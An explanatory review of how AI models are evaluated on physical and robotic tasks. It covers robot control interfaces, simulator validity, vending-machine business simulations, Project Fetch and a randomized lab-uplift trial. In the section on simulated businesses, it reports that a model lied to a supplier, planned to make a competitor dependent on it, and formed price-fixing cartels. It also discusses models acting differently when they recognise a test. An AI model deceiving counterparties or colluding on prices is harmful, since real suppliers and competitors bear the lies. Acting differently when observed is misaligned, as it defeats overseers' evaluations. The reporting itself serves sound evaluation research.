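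A pretrained walking policy avoids most of the timing problem. It handles balance at full speed, and the language model only has to send a new direction or speed from time to time.

### A pointer and a compass

Small additions to the controls made a large difference. In the arm tests, the researchers added a pointer, a small red X that the model can move over the gripper camera's picture. The model can then look up which object is at that spot and how far away it is. On a subset of ten tasks, the pointer raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 runs) to 32% (16 of 50). The 95% intervals are 2% to 16% without the pointer and 21% to 46% with it, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Every other model tested with the pointer also improved a lot.

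Depth maps (pictures that show distance) and labelled outlines of the objects contain similar information, but they hardly helped. Berman and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diffuse. The pointer returns a distance for one chosen spot, which may be easier to use in the next command. On a real robot, a depth sensor and a recognition program would have to supply this information, and their errors could reduce the gain.

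In the navigation tests, the models steered the robot dog using pictures from its forward camera. The eleven tasks included getting through a maze, finding a way round invisible walls and noticing that something was gradually distorting the robot's commands. A compass, which added the robot's heading in degrees to each picture, improved the results in every configuration and was the best aid overall. A camera behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

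These gains suggest that many failures came from missing information about where the robot or an object was. But the models also had trouble planning. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command in advance, with no camera. All the models improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after one example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a run, even after twenty practice runs.

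### Supervising a trained policy

The arm tests also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. The language models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly. But on the 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone.

The models failed runs by overruling good proposals from MolmoAct. Berman and colleagues counted how often each model accepted a proposal unchanged, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so most often. Mythos Preview was better at moving the arm directly but finished behind both because it overruled MolmoAct too often. One weakness of the count is that it treats a tiny adjustment the same as a complete change of direction.

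A model that accepts good proposals may have good judgement or may just accept everything. To find out which, the researchers created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 still followed MolmoAct's proposals fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed them much less, which suggests that they noticed MolmoAct was failing, although they often couldn't correct it. Several models did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the new tasks.

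The same supervisor can do harm on familiar tasks and good on new ones, as a simple formula shows:

change in success rate = (1 − p) × d × r − p × w × (1 − r)

Here p is the VLA's success rate alone, d is the share of its failing runs in which the supervisor steps in, w is the share of its otherwise successful runs in which the supervisor steps in, and r is the supervisor's chance of finishing the task after stepping in. For example, a hypothetical supervisor might have d at 80%, w at 10% and r at 30%. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time alone, this supervisor rescues 2.4% of all runs and spoils 6.3%, which lowers the success rate by about 4 percentage points. If the VLA never succeeds alone, the same supervisor raises the success rate by 24 points. The supervisor makes no net difference when the VLA succeeds about 77% of the time alone.

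A benefit was therefore easy to show on the new tasks, because no supervisor could do worse than zero. Each model made only 36 runs on them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*RoboDoctor* (2026), a system for correcting robot policies, starts with three warm-up runs in which a language model corrects the policy. If their average score is below 0.30, the language model takes over completely, and otherwise it keeps correcting. Three runs are very few for this decision. On a pass-or-fail task, a policy and language model that together succeed 40% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in five, and the system would then drop a useful policy.

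Stronger language models have made supervision more worthwhile. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, for a total of 510 runs. Astra succeeded in 46.7% of runs by itself, the VLA π0.5 in 41.4%, and the two together in 53.0%. A stronger policy, InternW0-Δ, succeeded in 49.2% of runs by itself and 56.0% with Astra. In the combined runs, Astra could hand control to the policy for up to ten seconds at a time and then take it back, but it didn't edit individual movements.

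Although success rose on average, it fell sharply on some tasks. The pair of Astra and InternW0-Δ did better than InternW0-Δ alone on 13 tasks, worse on 9 and equally well on 4. Success rose from 15% to 75% on a task with an apple on a shelf, but fell from 60% to 5% on a shop task. When InternW0-Δ works alone and succeeds at the shop task, it needs more than 4,100 of the 5,000 time steps allowed, so a dropped object or a failed handover between the arms leaves too little time to recover. Because results vary so much between tasks, the average effect on manipulation tasks in general could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 17.

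Part of the problem was that Astra could not give the policy a smaller goal, such as "close the lid", because Yao and colleagues had connected the two so that the policy always received the instruction for the whole task. Astra also handed control to the policy for about two-thirds of the time steps, including on tasks where the policy rarely succeeded.

### The real robot dog

Berman and colleagues also tried several models on a real Go2. They made few runs, because real-world runs have to happen one after another, and did not report success rates. Project Fetch had used the same type of robot, but Anthropic notes that its tasks did not involve low-level control.

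In one task, the robot started about 25 feet (7.6 metres) from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it. The model had to find the table and walk the robot to within a metre of it. Many models stopped too early, as they had in simulation. Some older models missed the table and claimed to be getting closer while the robot was moving away. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, and someone had to stop it. A simulated arena contains only the surfaces its designers put there, so one without glass would not reveal this mistake.

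On other walks, Opus 4.6 had a green crosshair in the middle of its camera image. At first this helped. The model noticed that a hallway was drifting to the left of the crosshair, concluded that the robot was facing too far right, and corrected its course. Later, it reasoned that a small bin ahead was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, but it didn't account for the width of the robot's body. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

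The researchers also asked models to take the robot once round the office corridors using only its camera. No model completed the circuit, whatever harness or aids it had. Some passed the opening to the next corridor without detecting it. Others continued as if the robot had already turned when it had not, or turned it too far and set off in the wrong direction.

Berman and colleagues write that these runs generally agreed with the simulated ones. They give no counts, so this can only mean that similar kinds of failure appeared in both. Results from a simulator do not always carry over to a real robot.

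### How much a weak interface can hide

The models in the July results are no longer the strongest, but the controls still matter a great deal for newer ones. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated tabletop tasks, three times each. They changed one part of the harness or one setting at a time and kept whatever worked best. The success rate rose from 43.3% to 90% with the same model.

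In the original version, Astra specified joint angles and received small images. In the final version, it specified gripper positions, made shorter moves between images, reasoned for longer and could send several moves in one reply. Larger images alone raised the success rate from 65% to 83.3%.

The 90% figure is probably a little high, because keeping the best of several noisy results partly selects for luck. On the full set of 120 tasks, the final version with help from a VLA succeeded 83.3% of the time. On a real arm, it succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the original version.

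Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of connecting Astra to the VLA. When Astra refined each of the VLA's proposals, the pair succeeded in 96.7% of runs on the 20 tasks, only four more runs than Astra alone. When Astra instead chose at each step whether to act or hand over, the success rate dropped to 58.3%, because Astra handed over most actions even when the VLA was unreliable.

A model that can write code may also change its own controls. When the harness required joint angles, Astra often wrote a program to calculate them from a target position. When Wu and colleagues prevented this, its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. An evaluator testing whether a model can command joints directly therefore has to check that it isn't using such a program.

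Good controls do not make every model capable, however. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same controls on the 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of its 2,100 runs and GPT-5.5 in 0.88%. A gap that large must come from the models or from how well the controls suited them. The researchers tried GPT-5.5 with only one set of controls, so its result doesn't show the most it could do.

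Where a model fails can also indicate whether better controls would help. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's individual actions on 12 benchmarks. Grasping was the most common problem, and only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, which suggests that Astra struggled more with carrying out actions than with choosing them. However, the 0.2% probably understates how often Astra chose wrongly, because the study compared each action with the intention Astra had stated for it. If Astra meant to pick up the wrong cup and did so, the action would count as a success.

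### Choosing and reporting the controls

Researchers disagree about which controls make the best test. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for seven simulated robot tasks. The models did better with high-level commands that people had designed, and worse as the researchers replaced these with more basic ones. Fu and colleagues recommend judging models mainly on the basic commands, because a high-level command may already solve the hard part. But Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation understates what it can do, since a real system would probably include a competent controller.

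Basic commands are better for comparing how well models work out movements for themselves. For an early warning of what a model could do in the world, evaluators should use the best controls that a user could realistically obtain, because a low score with poor controls is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

In either case, a report has to describe the interface as well as the model. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) sorts interfaces by what the language model produces and how that reaches the motors, which is a useful starting point. The model might produce a program, a geometric guide for the movement, joint commands, or guidance for a trained policy. If there is a trained policy, readers also need its score without the language model to tell whether supervision helped.

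The report should also state how often the model could act, whether the clock stopped while it was thinking, what camera and other sensor data it received, and any examples it was given, such as demonstrations. In tests by Yao and colleagues, one annotated demonstration raised Astra's successes on a two-handed task with a frame from 1 of 20 runs to 13 of 20. On a gear-fitting task, Astra succeeded in 3 of 20 runs with or without a demonstration.

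The report should also state the rule for ending a run. Du and colleagues found that 49.8% of Astra's successful runs contained at least one failed action. A harness that stopped at the first failed action would have recorded all of those runs as failures.

Searching for a good interface takes many runs. Wu and colleagues compared about 20 versions of their interface, with 60 runs each. At ten minutes a run, these would take about 200 hours on one real arm, whereas simulations can run in parallel.

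## Simulated versions and how well they predict the real result

Besides saving those 200 hours, a simulator starts every run from exactly the same scene, no motor overheats, and a robot that hits the table damages nothing. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated robot at about seven times real speed on one consumer graphics card.

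The objection to simulators is that their designers can only estimate how heavy a can is and how well a gripper holds it. Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate, and the simulation doesn't include customers with unusual requests. Leaving out wear makes a comparison between two policies fairer, but it also makes the simulator a worse guide to how a robot will perform after eight hours of work.

### Predicting a score and predicting a ranking

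Someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use needs the absolute score. If the simulator gives 90%, will the real robot succeed 90% of the time? A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs to know which is better. A simulator can be good at one of these and bad at the other, as four invented policies show:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
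|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 65% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Simulator X halves every score but keeps the order right. Simulator Y's scores are off by only 7.5 percentage points on average, but it wrongly ranks C above B.

Researchers usually report two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation between real scores R and simulated scores S:

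r = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √(Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²)

R̄ and S̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. Simulator X has a correlation of 1 because halving every score keeps the points on a line, so a high correlation is no evidence that the absolute scores are right. For Simulator Y, the formula gives 1,625 / √(1,875 × 1,725), or about 0.90.

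The second measure concerns wrong rankings. Four policies make six pairs, and Simulator Y ranks one pair wrongly, a rate of 17%. But this rate counts confusing two nearly equal policies the same as confusing a good one with a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, which the *AutoEval* study uses to measure ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap between that policy and any policy wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these gaps over all policies. For Simulator Y the gaps are 0, 10, 10 and 0 points, which average 5. If Simulator Y had swapped A and B instead, it would still have one wrong pair, but the measure would double to 10 points.

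Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include, and one clearly bad policy can make a simulator look good. Without policy D, for example, Simulator Y's correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.56.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues named their simulated scenes SIMPLER. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits SIMPLER with first showing that a simulator can evaluate policies built for real robot arms. Li and colleagues approximated the real scenes rather than trying to copy them exactly. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and coloured the objects and the robot's arm to match photographs. They also replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed the same path as the real one.

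The comparison rests on about 1,500 real runs. Six policies on a Google robot each had up to 216 runs over four tasks, and three policies on another arm, the WidowX, had roughly 100 each. The results for picking up a cola can, with 75 real runs per policy, were:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
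| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.98, and the mean maximum rank violation was 3.1 points. The averages over three groups of tasks were 0.92 and 5.6 points. A less demanding method, which checks how closely a policy's predicted movements match recorded demonstrations, did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and a mean maximum rank violation of 37.5 points.

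The simulator reversed the order of the top three policies, but their real order may be due to chance, because the gap between 92% and 85.3% is within chance for 75 runs each. Much of the high correlation also comes from the two weak policies. Among the four policies that succeeded in at least 76% of real runs, the correlation is only 0.62. Li and colleagues report ranking errors as well as correlation, because correlation is unstable when policies have similar real scores. The data support using SIMPLER to tell good policies from bad ones, but not to choose between good ones.

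The absolute scores are less reliable. For the can, the simulated rate ranged from 21 points too low to almost exactly right, so no single correction would fix all six. On a task of moving one object near another, Octo-Base succeeded in 35% of real runs and 4% of simulated ones.

Errors in the simulated physics had a limited effect. The researchers varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. Success rates on the affected tasks changed by up to 15%, but for the can, the correlation between simulated and real results stayed above 0.95. This result covers rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate.

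Li and colleagues also used the simulator to make a prediction. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm, and RT-1-X was less so. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. This is better evidence than a correlation over existing results, because nobody had tuned the simulator to match the new result.

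### PolaRiS and the pictures a robot sees

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but most recent VLAs also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Jain and colleagues also report that SIMPLER doesn't predict the results of recent general-purpose policies well. Their system, PolaRiS, starts with a two-to-five-minute video of the real scene. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional model made of small coloured discs that can be viewed from any angle, and a physics program simulates contact between objects. Setting up a new scene takes a person less than 20 minutes.

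*PolaRiS* compared policies in six matched pairs of real and simulated scenes at two universities. Each policy made 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per scene, for a total of 120 real runs. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst scene. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the policies' average progress in *RoboArena*, although the simulated scenes cover only a small part of what *RoboArena*'s evaluators tested.

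Running many simulated trials did not make up for a poor match between simulation and reality. On LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, each policy trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations and then made 4,500 runs. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, while their real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

PolaRiS briefly retrains each policy on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes before testing it in simulation. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulated score therefore comes from a retrained copy of the policy.

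Jain and colleagues attribute the need for retraining mostly to small differences between simulated and real pictures, such as missing shadows. To test this, they combined real and simulated parts in the same run. Performance didn't drop when the policy saw real pictures and a simulated arm determined the real arm's movements, but it dropped by about 25% when the policy saw simulated pictures and a real arm determined the movements.

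The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the images from the effect of the physics, because the gripper touched real objects in the first case and simulated ones in the second. Some of the drop could therefore come from simulated contact.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it covers so few policies. The main text lists four, and the appendix gives settings for five. A correlation of 0.9 over five policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99, if they are a random sample of the policies someone might want to test. With 30 policies, the interval would be about 0.80 to 0.95. Repeating the test in six scenes helps, but more runs of the same five policies can't show whether the simulator would rank a sixth correctly.

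### Using a video model as the simulator

A video model can replace the physics program. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model receives a picture of the starting scene and the movements the robot policy commands, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy responds to those pictures, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

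The researchers compared the system's predictions with more than 1,600 real runs on a two-armed robot. In the main test, they ran eight versions of one VLA on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones, but they were too low. A developer could still use the predictions to choose a version, but someone looking for an early warning might wrongly conclude that a robot can't yet do a task.

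The researchers also edited the starting pictures to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated the scenes in reality. For the best policy, the system correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most and soft toys least. The videos also showed why unfamiliar objects led to mistakes. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

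Video models are especially useful for situations that are too dangerous to set up. When told to grab a red block quickly, a simulated robot touched a person's hand near the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors on the keyboard. Researchers then repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This check is necessary because video models can invent events. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

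Success with one video model doesn't carry over to others. Jain and colleagues also tried an open model called Ctrl-World, which often produced false events when the robot touched objects. Its mean maximum rank violation was 22 points. They tested it in varied scenes, whereas the tasks in the main Veo test resembled the recordings used to train Veo.

Other software tests isolate one part of a physical task. The floor-plan test Blueprint-Bench, for example, checks spatial reasoning without any steering, contact or time pressure. A low score can help explain why a model gets lost in an office, but a model that scores well may still fail to deliver the butter.

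### Simulated businesses

A business simulator has to imitate customers and suppliers, who are harder to model than an object such as a can. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs' founders, tests long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly over a long period. Each step of running the simulated vending machine is simple, but the models often did worse as a run went on.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which the agent manages stock, prices, supplier negotiations and daily fees for a simulated year. It also lists what the second version added: adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to a July 2026 report on TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

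Scores have risen quickly, though not steadily. Futurism reports just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, describes that model as a step back in performance. Andon Labs also estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000; Opus 5's score is 18% of that. The estimate is a calculation rather than the result of a person running the simulated business.

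Several models can also compete in Vending-Bench Arena, where each runs its own machine at the same location. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The trade magazine Vending Times reports Opus 5's $11,182 as a result of this contest, but TechFeed attributes it to the single-agent test.

The method used for robots would show whether models that score better in simulation also run real shops better. Several models would each run the simulated business and a comparable real one, and researchers would compare the two rankings. Andon Labs had the equipment for part of such a test. Its *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with AI agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. But if each machine has its own customers, a difference in profit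 may come from the office and not the model, so a fair comparison would rotate the models between offices.

Anthropic presented Project Vend as the logical next step after Vending-Bench, but the agent in the real shop had a different job. Anthropic told it that it could sell more unusual things than office snacks, and customers could ask for them. So the shop's profit or loss can't confirm a Vending-Bench score, and a shop owner can't use the rise from $5,500 to $11,182 to predict how much more a newer model would earn.

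*AutoVend* (2026), one of several newer business simulations, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. This matters for a ranking by final balance because some of the models made money dishonestly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. Opus 4.8 had largely given up such tactics and scored lower than its predecessors, though that doesn't prove that honesty cost it money. If the simulator rewards lies that a real supplier would discover and punish, it may rank a dishonest model too high.

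### When a model recognises a test

A language model may also work out that its customers don't exist, which is called test recognition. It may then behave better than it would with real people because it expects someone to read the log, or worse because it expects nobody to be harmed. A simulated business contains many clues, such as a whole year that fits into a few thousand messages.

Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its internal business simulations. This is evidence of misconduct, but it doesn't show whether the model recognized the test. Fable 5 might do the same with real competitors, or it might have treated the simulation as a game in which only money counts. Reading the model's reasoning may help distinguish these explanations if it mentions a simulation, but a model could suspect one without writing it down.

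An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would run the same simulated business with and without obvious signs that it is artificial, then compare how often the model fixes prices. Telling a rate of 75% from one of 50% would take about 55 runs of each version. According to TechFeed, one year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 110 runs of that length would use 6.6 to 11 billion.

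Using a real shop solves part of the problem. Real suppliers deliver or fail to deliver regardless of how the model classifies them, so the outcome is real. But the agent still receives information about the shop as messages and numbers from its harness, and it can mistake a real shop for a simulated one. If it then lies to a supplier because it has classified the supplier as simulated, a real person receives the lie.

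A model can also recognise that it is being tested without thinking that the shop is simulated. Researchers watch an agent that runs a vending machine in an AI company's office, and the agent has good reason to suspect this. It may therefore behave differently there than it would in an ordinary shop that nobody is studying.

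## Timed and randomised comparisons with people

In the butter test and the simulated shops, a model works alone, so the score measures only what it can do by itself. In much physical work, though, a person does the job and asks a model for advice. Measuring how much that advice helps requires a different experiment.

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers randomly divide them into a group with AI and a group without, give both the same task and compare the results. They call the difference uplift. To measure autonomy, they give the task to the model and have people do as little of it as possible.

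How well a model does a task alone doesn't determine how much it helps people do it. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not program a robot dog alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Yet a team of people using the model took about half as long as a team without it. A model can also be able to do a job alone but give little help to a user who doesn't know what to ask.

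### Two teams and two robot dogs

In August 2025, Project Fetch brought together eight Anthropic researchers and engineers with little robotics experience in a warehouse. A random draw split them into two teams of four, one with Claude and the other with only the internet and one another. Each team had one day to make its robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. They first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally tried to write a program that would fetch the ball without a driver.

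This made eight tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone.

| Task | Team with Claude | Team without Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Done | Done | Left out |
| Connect to the camera | Done | Done | Done |
| Connect to the lidar (a laser scanner) | Done | Done | Done |
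| Write a program for driving the robot | Done | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball by driving with that program | Done | Done | Not timed |
| Track the robot's path | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a program that detects the ball | Done | Not done | Done |
| Fetch the ball without a driver | Not done | Not done | Not done |

The team with Claude spent a total of 181 minutes on the camera, the lidar, the driving program and the path tracking, while the team without Claude spent 361 minutes.

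Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. One member then worked on the lidar until nearly the end of the day, while the others moved on.

The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing the driving program and tracking the robot's path. But its driver had to steer by occasional still pictures, while the other team's program showed live video. The team with Claude had almost solved the path tracking in the same time, but its plot was flipped. The team tried a different approach, failed, and then went back and fixed the original. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, and Anthropic thinks some of that code was a distraction.

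### Why two teams are too few

Random assignment works by averaging out differences between people. If one of the eight participants happens to be very good at connecting hardware, whichever team gets that person has an advantage. With a hundred people in each group, such differences would mostly cancel out. Teammates also share their mistakes, so the experiment gives two independent results, one per team, rather than eight.

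Suppose that Claude made no difference at all. One team would still be faster, and half the time it would be the team with Claude. With more teams, a clean sweep, in which every team with Claude beats every team without it, becomes less likely to happen by luck:

chance of a clean sweep by luck = 1 / (number of ways to choose which half of the teams gets Claude)

If Claude made no difference and half the teams were randomly assigned to use it, the chance that every team with Claude would beat every team without it would be 1 in 2 for two teams, 1 in 6 for four and 1 in 20 for six. So even a perfect result would need six teams to reach the usual 5% level. The size of the gap is better evidence than its direction, but judging whether 180 minutes is a large gap requires knowing how much two teams without Claude normally differ.

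Project Fetch shows how easily factors other than AI can produce a gap between teams. The team with Claude was also faster at driving the robot with the manufacturer's controller, although neither team was using AI at that point. The Claude team had received the only standalone controller, and the other team had to download a phone app.

The organisers' hint helped the team without Claude, so it probably narrowed the gap. But all the participants used Claude every day at work, and those who had to do without it said this felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people who are less used to AI.

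Anthropic also calculated one of its published statistics as if the experiment had been larger than it was. It counted emotional words in recordings of the teams and reports that the team without Claude used more negative ones, with a p-value of 0.0017 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one). With only eight people, the same test could not give a value below about 0.02, even if all four members of one team had scored higher than all four of the other. The analysis must have counted smaller units, such as stretches of conversation, which are not independent of one another. Everyone on the team without Claude had also just seen the other team's robot charge at their table, which could explain some of the negative words.

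Project Fetch gives a close view of where the time went. The organisers watched one team follow bad advice from the internet while the other used Claude to compare methods. This makes it believable that Claude helped the second team connect, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude halves the time such work takes.

### The model without the team

For the 2026 experiment, Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished, about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without. With ball detection included, it averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds over the three runs, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude.

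The model also wrote only 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team with Claude, and much of it worked on the first attempt. Its times varied little between runs, with one exception. One attempt at detecting the ball took much longer, probably because the model had chosen an outdated algorithm.

Human involvement in the model's work was small but may have affected the result. The teams had lost most of their time deciding how to connect, and a researcher who plugs in a cable may have made part of that decision for the model. The model also learns that it has finished a task when a researcher approves the next one. The human times may be overstated, because the lidar work overlapped with other tasks and adding up the task times may count some hours twice. These problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 19, but they make the exact factor unreliable.

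Anthropic didn't use its strongest model. In preliminary trials with Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers' experimental setup and the way they served the model prevented a fair comparison.

Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and lined it up, but controlled the push poorly. The people in 2025 had failed at the same point when they tried to program the robot. But when they used a handheld controller, they could nudge the ball back after some practice. When they saw the ball roll off course, they related the error to their last command and adjusted the next one.

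### What the stopwatch measured

Every task with a time for Opus 4.7 consists of connecting to the robot or writing a program. In the other three tasks, the ball has to move. Anthropic left out one of these, did not time another, and saw the model fail the third. This limits the construct validity of the "twenty times faster" result, which fairly describes how quickly Claude can set up and program an unfamiliar robot but not how well it can make the robot do physical work.

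Fetching the ball was also a programming task. One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of it. But a programmer finds mistakes in such a program differently from mistakes in connecting to a camera. If a camera connection fails, no picture arrives, so the model can see the failure at once and try again. A program that pushes a ball can run without any error and still send the ball off to one side. To improve it, someone has to watch the ball roll, work out what went wrong and run the robot again.

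Anthropic thinks Claude could very likely manage this with more time and better software around it. That may be right, since the task doesn't require fast control of each leg, which the models failed at in later tests on the same type of robot. Still, a part that the model can't do limits how much time it saves overall. Suppose a person needs two hours to get the push right. The whole job would then take 384 minutes if the rest went at the pace of the team with Claude and 132 minutes if it went at Opus 4.7's pace, so the speedup would be about 3 times instead of 22.

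The two experiments support Anthropic's claim, made after the first one, that "uplift often precedes autonomy". Claude could only help people connect to the robot in the first experiment, but ten months later it connected alone in minutes. It is unclear whether the same will happen with the ball, because the team with Claude didn't succeed at that in 2025 either.

### A laboratory trial with 153 people

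A much larger experiment studied only AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work that could also be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

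An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with the internet only. The first group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. For the other group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in the basics of using AI before being assigned to a group.

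The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together. The researchers registered the main measure before the work began, which kept them from choosing a more flattering one later.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed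 the result.

The trial was large enough to detect a difference between the success rates the researchers had expected, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is nearly a doubling of the success rate. Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group.

Outsiders had made the same mistake. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and forecasters with a good track record came closest, at 8% and 16%.

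### Getting more out of a few successes

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold). The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%. For the core tasks, the same model gave a factor of about 1.3, although the people with AI had finished the core sequence slightly less often.

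The estimate can have the opposite direction because it also uses evidence from tasks where the group with AI did better. It therefore depends on the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Hong and colleagues also did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. The upper end of the estimate is the most useful part, because an effect much larger than 2.6 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

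Partial progress also suggests a small benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because participants had to finish the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to appear at every later step.

The trial also shows why researchers count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Excluding the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions raises the figures to 79.7% and 62.5% and makes the difference significant. But people may have left for reasons related to their group, which would make a comparison of those who remained unfair.

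### Why good models may not help much

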